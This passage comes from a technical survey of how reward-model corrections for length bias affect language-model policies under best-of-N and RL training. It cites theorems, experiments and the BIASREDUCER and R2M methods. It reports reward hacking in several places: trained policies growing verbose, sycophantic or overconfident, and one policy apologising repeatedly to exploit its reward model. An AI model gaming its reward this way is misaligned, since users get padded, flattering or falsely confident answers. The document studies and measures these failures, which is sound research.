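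With a fixed KL penalty, removing the length weight changes only length. The policy also ends up closer to the starting model, because no other reward term replaces the length weight. If the developer lowers $\beta$ to 0.92 so that the policy moves as far as it did before, quality and confidence rise to 1.51 and 0.92, as in best-of-16.

### The possible outcomes of a correction

Lamparth and colleagues classify a correction by comparing two policies that start from the same model with the same $\beta$, one optimal for the original reward and the other for the corrected reward. The classification depends on how expected true reward changes and whether the average of any spurious feature other than the target changes. The category names below are simplified versions of theirs.

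| Change in true reward | Other spurious features unchanged | Another spurious feature changed |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Success with side effects |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

In the three-feature example, suppose quality is the true reward and length and confidence are both spurious. With the penalty $\beta$ fixed, the correction makes responses much shorter but counts as having no effect, because quality and confidence do not change. If the developer retunes $\beta$, the correction counts as a success with side effects. By the same comparison, it is also a success with side effects for best-of-16, although the formal definitions cover only KL-penalised policies.

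Overcorrection may occur because the correction is too strong or because the target carries information that the reward needs. To tell these causes apart, Lamparth and colleagues suggest subtracting several different fractions of the feature's contribution instead of all of it. If some fraction gives more true reward than no correction, the full correction was too strong. If none does, rescaling the correction won't help.

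The outcome can also depend on which audit data the developer used to fit the correction. Lamparth and colleagues give an example in which the reward contains both length and its square, and longer responses tend to be slightly better. They compare two sets of audit responses, with the same reward model and starting policy. When the audit lengths centre on the starting model's average, the estimated reliance on length is 1.00. Subtracting it lowers the true reward by 0.10 and changes a second spurious feature, which is harmful substitution. When the audit responses are 1.5 standard deviations shorter, the estimate is −1.40, so the correction adds a bonus for length. This raises the true reward by 0.14 and counts as a success with side effects.

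### One test result, four outcomes

The first theorem covers every score that a developer could compute from the audit distribution, using the original reward, the corrected reward, the features and even the true reward. Examples are ranking accuracy, win rates, accuracy on style-controlled pairs, correlations, any combination of these, and the scores from RewardBench and RM-Bench. By this theorem, four cases can have identical values for all such scores even though the correction is a success in the first, a success with side effects in the second, a harmful substitution in the third and an overcorrection in the fourth.

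The proof builds these cases from three features, which can stand for length, confidence and quality. The true reward is quality alone. The original reward is the sum of all three, and the corrected reward leaves out length. In the audit data, the features are independent and standard normal. All of this stays fixed while the starting policy varies.

Each starting policy's features also have a mean of zero and a variance of one, but they may be correlated. If $\Sigma$ is their covariance matrix and $w$ contains the reward's weights, the optimal policy has average features

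$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\Phi] = \frac{\Sigma w}{\beta}$$

Removing a length weight of 1 therefore changes the average of every other feature by minus its correlation with length, divided by $\beta$. With $\beta = 1$, the four starting policies could have these correlations:

| Length and confidence | Length and quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
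| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Success with side effects |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.5 | −0.25 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

Removing a reward for length helps if a model's longer responses are usually worse, because the reward pulls the policy away from quality. But if longer responses are usually better, the reward had been helping by accident. Neither pattern appears in the audit data, where length and quality are uncorrelated.

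Confidence falls in the two rows where it changes. The term "substitution" suggests that the policy exploits confidence more, but the definition counts any change in a spurious feature, including a desirable one. The proof could easily include the more worrying case, where confidence rises. A correlation of −0.5 between length and confidence would make confidence rise by 0.5 without changing the rest of the argument.

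The theorem varies only the starting policy, so it shows that the same corrected reward model can help one language model and harm another. A test that ignores the language model can't distinguish these cases. This is a problem for public benchmarks, because developers use them to choose reward models for many different policies. It is less of a problem for developers who test on responses from the model they are about to train.

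Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge this exception. If the audit responses come from the starting policy and $\beta$ is known, the developer can weight each response by $e^{\tilde r/\beta}$, normalise the weights within each prompt, and estimate the optimised policy's averages without training it. Doing this for both rewards shows how the other features change and, if the responses have true-reward labels, how the true reward changes.

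The estimate gets worse quickly as the policy moves away from its starting point. With normally distributed scores, $n$ weighted responses are about as informative as $n e^{-d^2}$ unweighted ones, where $d$ is the standard deviation of the score divided by $\beta$. In the three-feature example, $d$ is 1.77 before the correction, so 1,000 weighted responses are as informative as about 44 unweighted ones. At $d = 3$, they are less informative than a single unweighted response, and the estimate depends almost entirely on the few highest-scoring responses.

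*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) applies this kind of weighting to training instead of testing. The method periodically refits the reward model during reinforcement learning and gives more weight to training responses that the current policy is likely to produce. This improved results on summarisation and chatbot tasks. The method requires each response's probability under the model that wrote it, which is a problem for preference data pooled from many models.

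### Reward scale

Even with a fixed starting policy, ranking accuracy does not measure the scale of the reward. Halving every score changes no ranking, but it has the same effect on the optimal policy as doubling $\beta$. In the three-feature example, halving the scores would halve the expected quality gain under a fixed penalty.

A correction usually changes the scale as well as the target feature. In the example, removing the length weight reduced the standard deviation of the scores by 40%. A correction can also increase it if length has a positive weight but correlates so negatively with the other rewarded features that it cancels more of their spread than it adds. Lamparth and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the spread of the scores before and after a correction, or rescaling the corrected reward to the original spread.

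Whether a correction looks harmful can depend on the scale of the reward. Suppose that quality and length have a correlation of 0.48 among the starting model's responses, as in the first constructed example, while confidence remains independent. Under a fixed penalty, removing the length weight lowers the expected quality gain from $2.45/\beta$ to $1.39/\beta$, which is an overcorrection. In best-of-16, which ignores scale, the same correction raises the gain from 1.34 to 1.51. The corrected reward picks out quality better, but with the same $\beta$ it changes the policy less.

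Some reinforcement-learning software also divides rewards by their standard deviation in each training batch. This partly undoes a change in reward scale, but the divisor changes as the policy does. Matching the spread of two models' rewards on the audit data therefore doesn't guarantee equal optimization pressure during training.

### What is enough to identify the outcome

By the second theorem, a developer can identify the outcome by also examining the responses of both optimised policies. The developer trains or selects with the original reward, does the same with the corrected reward, and compares the two policies on average true reward and on the average of every listed spurious feature.

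The proof is short because these averages define the outcomes. The theorem is useful in practice because it specifies what to measure. An evaluation that compares only the quality of the two policies can't distinguish a success from a success with side effects, and neither can one that also measures length but no other spurious feature.

The true reward is the hardest part to obtain. A developer has to estimate it from human ratings, questions with known answers or an automatic judge. A judge that shares the reward model's preferences will also share its mistakes, so Lamparth and colleagues advise using one that is independent of the reward.

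With a finite sample, no measured change is exactly zero. Lamparth and colleagues ignore changes smaller than a chosen multiple of their standard error, but count a significant change in any feature as a side effect or substitution. They don't adjust for the number of features, because they prefer false alarms to missed cases. With ten independent features and the usual 5% threshold, a correction that changed none of them would still trigger a false alarm about 40% of the time.

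The second theorem depends only on the policies before and after the correction, so it also applies to methods such as DPO, which have no separate reward model. The first theorem applies to DPO when the developer edits its implicit reward directly. Lamparth and colleagues expect the same limitation for changes to DPO's loss or training data, but don't prove it.

### How far the argument reaches

The first theorem is an existence result, so it shows that fixed tests can't guarantee success, but it doesn't show that they usually mislead. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found a weak positive correlation between reward models' accuracy and the performance of the resulting policies. It also reports that reward models with similar accuracy could produce different policies. Lamparth and colleagues report rank correlations of 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for PPO, a reinforcement-learning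 algorithm, across ten reward models trained with increasing amounts of label noise. These correlations are useful for rejecting poor reward models but less useful for judging corrections, which may leave accuracy almost unchanged while altering the policy's style.

The proof also relies on linear rewards and normally distributed features. Lamparth and colleagues also obtained all the outcomes with a squared length term, and simulations with 100,000 preference samples matched their predictions in all eight settings. The simulations confirm the algebra but don't show how often each outcome occurs with real language models.

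The labels depend on which features the developer lists and declares spurious. If confident wording makes correct answers more useful, the developer might treat confidence as relevant to the true reward. The same correction in best-of-16 would then simply be labelled a success, even though the selected responses would be identical. Under Lamparth and colleagues' definition, a partly useful feature counts as relevant, so a policy can exploit the useless part of that feature without being labelled as a case of substitution. A feature missing from the list, such as emoji use, can change without affecting the label. A full test of both policies can therefore show at most that no substitution occurred among the measured features.

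Averages can also hide harmful changes. Suppose half of a policy's answers are correct, and a correction lowers the policy's stated confidence from 80% to 70% on correct answers and raises it from 60% to 70% on incorrect ones. Average confidence stays at 70%, so the taxonomy shows no change in this feature, but users can no longer tell from the stated confidence which answers to trust. Detecting this would require measuring confidence separately for correct and incorrect answers.

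## Experiments that optimise a policy against a corrected reward

Testing whether a corrected reward model produces a better policy requires optimising a policy against it and examining the responses. Few researchers have done this with only the head changed. In the experiments described here, they edit the head by a formula, subtract a length penalty from the reward, or update the head while the policy trains. None of the experiments uses a head refitted on balanced preference pairs, so they provide only indirect evidence about last-layer retraining.

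### Best-of-N with an edited head

Liu and colleagues used *BIASREDUCER*, their formula for editing a reward head, on a seven-billion-parameter reward model called RM-Mistral-7B. They used the original and edited heads to choose among responses generated by two small language models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. All heads scored the same pool of 16, 64 or 256 responses to each prompt, so any difference between the chosen responses comes from the head. The researchers selected the edits on one set of prompts and tested them on another.

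RM-Mistral-7B is a favourable case. Of the five reward models in the study, it had the lowest accuracy when humans voted for the shorter response (20.3%) and gained the most from the edits (35.8 points). A reward model with a weaker bias would probably change less.

Claude Sonnet 5, a language model from Anthropic, rated the quality of each response from 1 to 10 and separately assessed whether the response was unnecessarily verbose. The table compares the original head with the version that combines several edits.

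| Policy and N | Quality, original | Quality, edited | Verbose, original | Verbose, edited | Words, original | Words, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, 16 | 4.84 | 4.97 | 65% | 55% | 246 | 221 |
| Qwen3-4B, 64 | 4.82 | 4.85 | 64% | 55% | 253 | 220 |
| Qwen3-4B, 256 | 4.96 | 4.97 | 65% | 59% | 265 | 228 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, 16 | 4.16 | 4.39 | 70% | 57% | 263 | 225 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, 64 | 4.54 | 4.58 | 72% | 57% | 263 | 218 |
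| Llama-3.2-3B, 256 | 4.43 | 4.49 | 74% | 62% | 267 | 225 |

On average, the edited head chose responses that were 14% shorter, and the share of verbose ones fell by 11 percentage points. Judged quality rose in all six comparisons, but by less than 0.1 in four of them. The safest interpretation is that the edit shortened responses without lowering their judged quality.

A single edit improved quality about as much as the combined edits, with an average gain of 0.10 compared with 0.08. The combined edits reduced verbosity more, lowering the share of verbose responses by 11 points compared with eight for the single edit.

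Going from 16 to 256 responses raises the KL divergence from about 1.8 to 4.5 nats. Neither head's choices got worse over this range, so the experiment can't show whether the edit would delay the fall in true reward that Gao and colleagues found under heavier optimisation. Liu and colleagues also don't report a quality score for a single randomly chosen response, which would show how much selection with either head helped.

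### Reinforcement learning with an edited head

The same study trained both language models with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm. For each prompt, the policy writes a group of responses, and the reward model scores them. In the standard version of GRPO, response $j$ then gets the advantage

$$A_j = \frac{r_j - \bar r}{s_r}$$

where $\bar r$ is the mean reward in the group and $s_r$ is the standard deviation. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more probable and the others less probable. These groups are samples for one prompt and have nothing to do with the groups of label and spurious feature in group DRO.

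Dividing by $s_r$ cancels differences in reward scale, but it also increases the influence of the remaining features when one is removed, much as in best-of-N. In the three-feature example with quality, length and confidence, a one-standard-deviation increase in confidence raises the original reward by 0.31 standard deviations. After the correction removes length, the same increase raises the corrected reward by 0.52 standard deviations. An experiment with GRPO should therefore check whether the policy becomes more confident.

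Liu and colleagues trained each policy once with the original head and once with the combined edits, keeping the prompts, KL penalty and training schedule the same. Claude Sonnet 5 judged the responses that the policies gave to 100 new prompts after 80 rounds of training.

| Policy | Reward head | Quality | Verbose | Sycophantic | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Before training | 4.24 | 53% | 6% | 274 |
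| Qwen3-4B | Original | 4.29 | 74% | 8% | 331 |
| Qwen3-4B | Edited | 4.53 | 58% | 4% | 285 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Before training | 3.85 | 66% | 6% | 301 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Original | 4.02 | 70% | 11% | 318 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Edited | 4.01 | 55% | 3% | 291 |

When Qwen3-4B was trained with the original head, its responses grew by 57 words but their quality rose by only 0.05, which fits the everyday sense of reward hacking. The edited head prevented most of the growth and raised quality by 0.29. For Llama-3.2-3B, both heads improved quality equally, but training with the edited head made responses less verbose than the untrained policy's, while training with the original head made them more verbose.

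For each policy, verbosity was about 15 points lower with the edited head than with the original, a difference of roughly twice the standard error for samples of 100. The sycophancy figures are based on fewer cases. Across both policies, the judge found 19 sycophantic responses in 200 with the original head, seven with the edited head and 12 before training. These results suggest that the edit helps, but for Qwen3-4B alone the two heads differ by only four responses.

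The difference in Qwen3-4B's quality is also uncertain. If the ratings had a standard deviation of two points, which is a guess, the standard error of the difference between two independent samples would be about 0.28, larger than the observed difference of 0.24. Using the same prompts for both policies would reduce that error, but one training run per head is not enough to measure chance differences between runs.

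Every figure except the word counts comes from one AI judge. The judge is instructed not to reward length, formatting, flattery or a confident tone for their own sake, which makes it a better check than a judge with no such warning. However, its instructions also describe a response with a padded point as worth only 5 or 6 out of 10. The quality and verbosity measures are therefore not fully independent, because a shorter response can score higher on quality for the same reason that it counts as less verbose. The researchers didn't collect human ratings or use questions with known answers, either of which could have shown whether the policies had become more accurate.

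The judge also recorded whether each response expressed more confidence than its evidence supported. Liu and colleagues don't report those results for either experiment, so it's possible that the edited head replaced some verbosity with overconfidence. They also don't report sycophancy for best-of-N.

### A length penalty that raised confidence

Lamparth and colleagues observed such a replacement in their own GRPO experiment. They left the reward model unchanged and subtracted a penalty for length from its score:

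$$\tilde r(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\,\frac{n_{\text{tok}}}{100}$$

Here $n_{\text{tok}}$ is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the response. The policy was Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and an eight-billion-parameter Skywork model supplied the reward. The researchers trained the policy for 600 steps on prompts from UltraFeedback, a collection of instructions for chatbots, with $\lambda$ set to 0, 4 or 8. They ran each setting with four random seeds.

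The penalty shortened responses, as intended, but it also made the policy state more confidence in its answers. Accuracy fell on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions that the policy answers in its own words, and did not change on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at the level of the untrained policy, so the penalty, rather than reinforcement learning in general, caused the changes. Lamparth and colleagues classify the outcome as harmful substitution.

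The stable MMLU results suggest that the policy could still recognise correct answers. It may have done worse on open questions because it stopped writing out steps that helped it reach an answer, although the reported results don't test this explanation.

The policy can become more confident even if the reward model gives confidence no extra weight. Caveats add length, so at $\lambda = 8$ a ten-token caveat lowers the reward by 0.8 points. More generally, if the starting model's confident answers tend to be shorter, any reduction in the reward for length can raise confidence. A refitted head could therefore raise it too.

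However, the two corrections may have effects of very different sizes. Refitting a head on balanced pairs changes the length weight by an amount that depends on the data, whereas the developer chooses the length penalty and can set it far above what would cancel the reward model's preference for length. At $\lambda = 8$, an extra 100 tokens lowers the reward by eight points. For comparison, a related Skywork model scored chosen responses an average of 10.7 points above rejected ones in the tests by Fein and colleagues. A penalty this heavy may have overcorrected by a wide margin and trained the policy to favour brevity over careful answers. The experiment is good evidence that correcting for length can make a policy overconfident, but not that a modest change to the head would do so.

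It also shows why the missing confidence results for *BIASREDUCER* matter, because a judge who saw only that responses had become shorter and less padded could have called the length penalty a success too.

### What published corrections leave unmeasured

Lamparth and colleagues also reviewed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference learning and found that none reported the evidence needed to certify a successful correction. Some studies observed signs of substitution but treated them as an isolated anomaly, a trade-off between capabilities or noise in the judge.

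The review doesn't show that the 30 corrections failed, because a study can lack the necessary measurements even if its method works. The standard is also demanding, since even a desirable change in another spurious feature prevents certification under the paper's definitions. More direct evidence comes from the paper's own tests of two published length corrections on five reward models. The paper reports that tests on fixed responses hid failures of these corrections. These cases show that the problem occurs outside the constructed examples in the proofs, but not that it is the usual result.

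In a separate study of eight language models, Lamparth and colleagues found links between response length and sycophancy, which they describe as a precondition for substitution. Whether a length correction would make a policy more or less sycophantic depends on the sign of the link and the direction of the correction.

One recommendation is to test a correction with at least two starting policies, using either best-of-N or training, and to report changes in length, confidence and sycophancy alongside correctness and the usual benchmark scores. The *BIASREDUCER* experiments meet much of this standard, with two policies and both ways of optimising, but fall short on confidence and correctness. Training with the edited head led to higher judged quality for Qwen3-4B but not for Llama-3.2-3B.

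### Updating the head while the policy trains

A correction made before policy training can become outdated as the policy's responses change. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by updating part of the reward model after each round of policy training. The paper cites last-layer retraining work by Kirichenko et al. and LaBonte et al. as a reason to freeze the backbone and train only the parts above it.

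Their method, R2M, changes more than the head, because it also gives the reward model access to the policy's own features. One round of training works as follows:

1. The policy writes several responses to each prompt, and the system saves the features that the policy's last layer computed for each token.
2. The reward model's frozen backbone computes its usual feature vector $h$. A small attention module then uses $h$ to select relevant information from the policy's features and combines it into a second vector, $\hat h$.
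3. The head scores the mixture $\omega h + (1-\omega)\hat h$. The weight $\omega$ starts near 1 and falls to a minimum of 0.6 or 0.7, which it reaches before the middle of training.
4. The reinforcement-learning algorithm updates the policy with these scores.
5. For each prompt, the system labels the highest-scoring response as chosen and the lowest-scoring one as rejected. It trains the head and the attention module on these pairs, then starts the next round.

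The loss in step 5 combines the usual Bradley–Terry loss with a term that encourages the scores of a group to differ:

$$L = (1-\alpha)L_{\text{BT}} - \alpha\sum_j p_j \log p_j$$

Here $\alpha$ is 0.3, and the $p_j$ are probabilities computed from the group's scores, standardised to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The term favours groups in which one response stands out from the rest. Huang and colleagues say that it widens the gaps between scores, but doubling every gap leaves it unchanged because the scores are standardised.

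Like Deep Feature Reweighting, R2M freezes the backbone, but it lacks the balanced data. It updates the head on the policy's latest responses, which makes the training data more relevant but doesn't make the labels more reliable. No person labels the new pairs, so if the head favours long responses, the response labelled as chosen will usually be long, and training on it can strengthen the bias.

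Huang and colleagues tested R2M with GRPO and with RLOO, a similar algorithm that compares each reward with the average of the others in its group but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. They also tested a simpler version of R2M that updates only the head and doesn't use the policy's features. Of their experiments, this one is the closest to last-layer retraining.

The table gives win rates. Those for the chat policies come from AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark with an AI judge, and are statistically adjusted for response length. For the Pythia policy, GPT-4 compared the policy's summaries of Reddit posts with reference summaries.

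| Policy and algorithm | Fixed reward model | Only the head updated | R2M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, GRPO | 22.7% | 23.5% | 25.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, RLOO | 21.9% | 23.2% | 24.8% |
| Llama3-8B, GRPO | 29.5% | 32.0% | 35.6% |
| Llama3-8B, RLOO | 28.4% | 31.0% | 34.5% |
| Pythia-2.8B summaries, GRPO | 75.2% | 67.0% | 81.0% |
| Pythia-2.8B summaries, RLOO | 75.3% | 66.9% | 81.6% |

Updating only the head raised the win rate by one to three points on chat but lowered it by about eight points on summaries. Huang and colleagues explain the small gains by noting that the labels come from the reward model's own scores. They describe the head updates as an improvement over ordinary reinforcement learning, but this is true only on chat. The head-only version used the learning rate they had set for R2M, so a better rate might have changed the result.

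The full R2M method improved every result, but its advantage depends on information from the policy. Replacing the policy's features with random noise of the same mean and variance lowered the Llama3-8B win rate under RLOO from 34.5% to 25.4%, below the 28.4% for the fixed reward model. R2M's success is therefore weak evidence that retraining a head alone would help.

The preference pairs also contribute less than the design suggests. Without the Bradley–Terry loss, the same policy had a win rate of 31.5%, so about half of the gain over the fixed reward model remained. In that version, the only signal of which response was better came from the scores the reward model had already learned to give.

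### Did the updated rewards reduce hacking?

Length is the only spurious feature that Huang and colleagues report for the policies. Their chat experiments used a fixed reward model, the same Skywork model that Lamparth and colleagues used. GRPO training against it lengthened Qwen2.5-3B's average response from 2,218 to 3,012 characters and Llama3-8B's from 1,899 to 2,216. Such growth gives developers a reason to correct for length.

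R2M kept average response lengths to 2,871 and 2,011 characters, shorter than with the fixed reward model but still longer than before training. Updating only the head made responses slightly longer than the fixed reward model did under GRPO and slightly shorter under RLOO. One would expect this from a procedure that never balances the pairs for length.

Huang and colleagues also report the reward model's accuracy on 1,024 pairs from UltraFeedback's test data. It rose from 72.3% for the fixed model to 77.4% after R2M training with Qwen2.5-3B and 78.6% with Llama3-8B. They did not separate aligned from conflicting pairs, so the gain could come from either group. Higher average rewards during training are even weaker evidence, because R2M changes the model that gives those rewards.

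In the study's direct example of reward hacking, a reward model had learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. The policy then apologised persistently, and training collapsed. To test whether a policy's own features could reveal such behaviour, the researchers sorted responses to each prompt by hand into eight that exploited the reward and eight normal ones. The features had an average cosine similarity of 0.67 among the exploiting responses and 0.75 among the normal ones, but only 0.45 between the two groups.

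This suggests that a policy's features can help identify reward hacking. However, an obvious pattern such as repeated apologies is probably also detectable from the reward model's frozen features. If so, an ordinary refit on labelled good and bad responses that contain apologies might correct the head without information from the policy. Huang and colleagues did not test a refit with trusted labels during reinforcement learning.

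### When the size of the features is the problem

Hong and colleagues give a different explanation of over-optimisation. They trace it to large differences in the lengths, or norms, of a reward model's feature vectors. Leaving out the constant, a linear head's score is

$$r = \lVert w\rVert\,\lVert h\rVert\cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the head and the features. Suppose the head has length one and two responses both have a cosine of 0.1. If their feature vectors have norms of 50 and 100, they score 5 and 10. The Bradley–Terry formula then gives the second response a 99% chance of winning, although its features point no more closely in the direction that the head rewards.

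Refitting or editing the head changes its angle to the feature vector $h$ but not $\lVert h\rVert$. If some unusual responses have very large feature vectors, even a small error in the new head's direction can give them extreme scores. Best-of-N and reinforcement learning favour high scores, so they would tend to find such responses. A test on ordinary preference pairs might contain none of them.

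This explanation fits the earlier evidence that score gaps grow mainly through the backbone during training, and it is compatible with a bias towards length or confidence. The largest feature vectors might belong to long or confident responses. In that case, projecting out the right direction would remove much of their advantage. But if their size comes from many directions, removing a few would leave most of the problem.

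The two explanations call for different remedies. If the head's direction is badly chosen, retraining the head on balanced pairs can give it better weights. Widely varying norms come from the backbone, so a developer would have to limit them while training the backbone or rescale the features before they reach the head. The experiments with *BIASREDUCER* and R2M don't distinguish between these causes, because neither study reports the feature norms of the responses its policies learned to produce.
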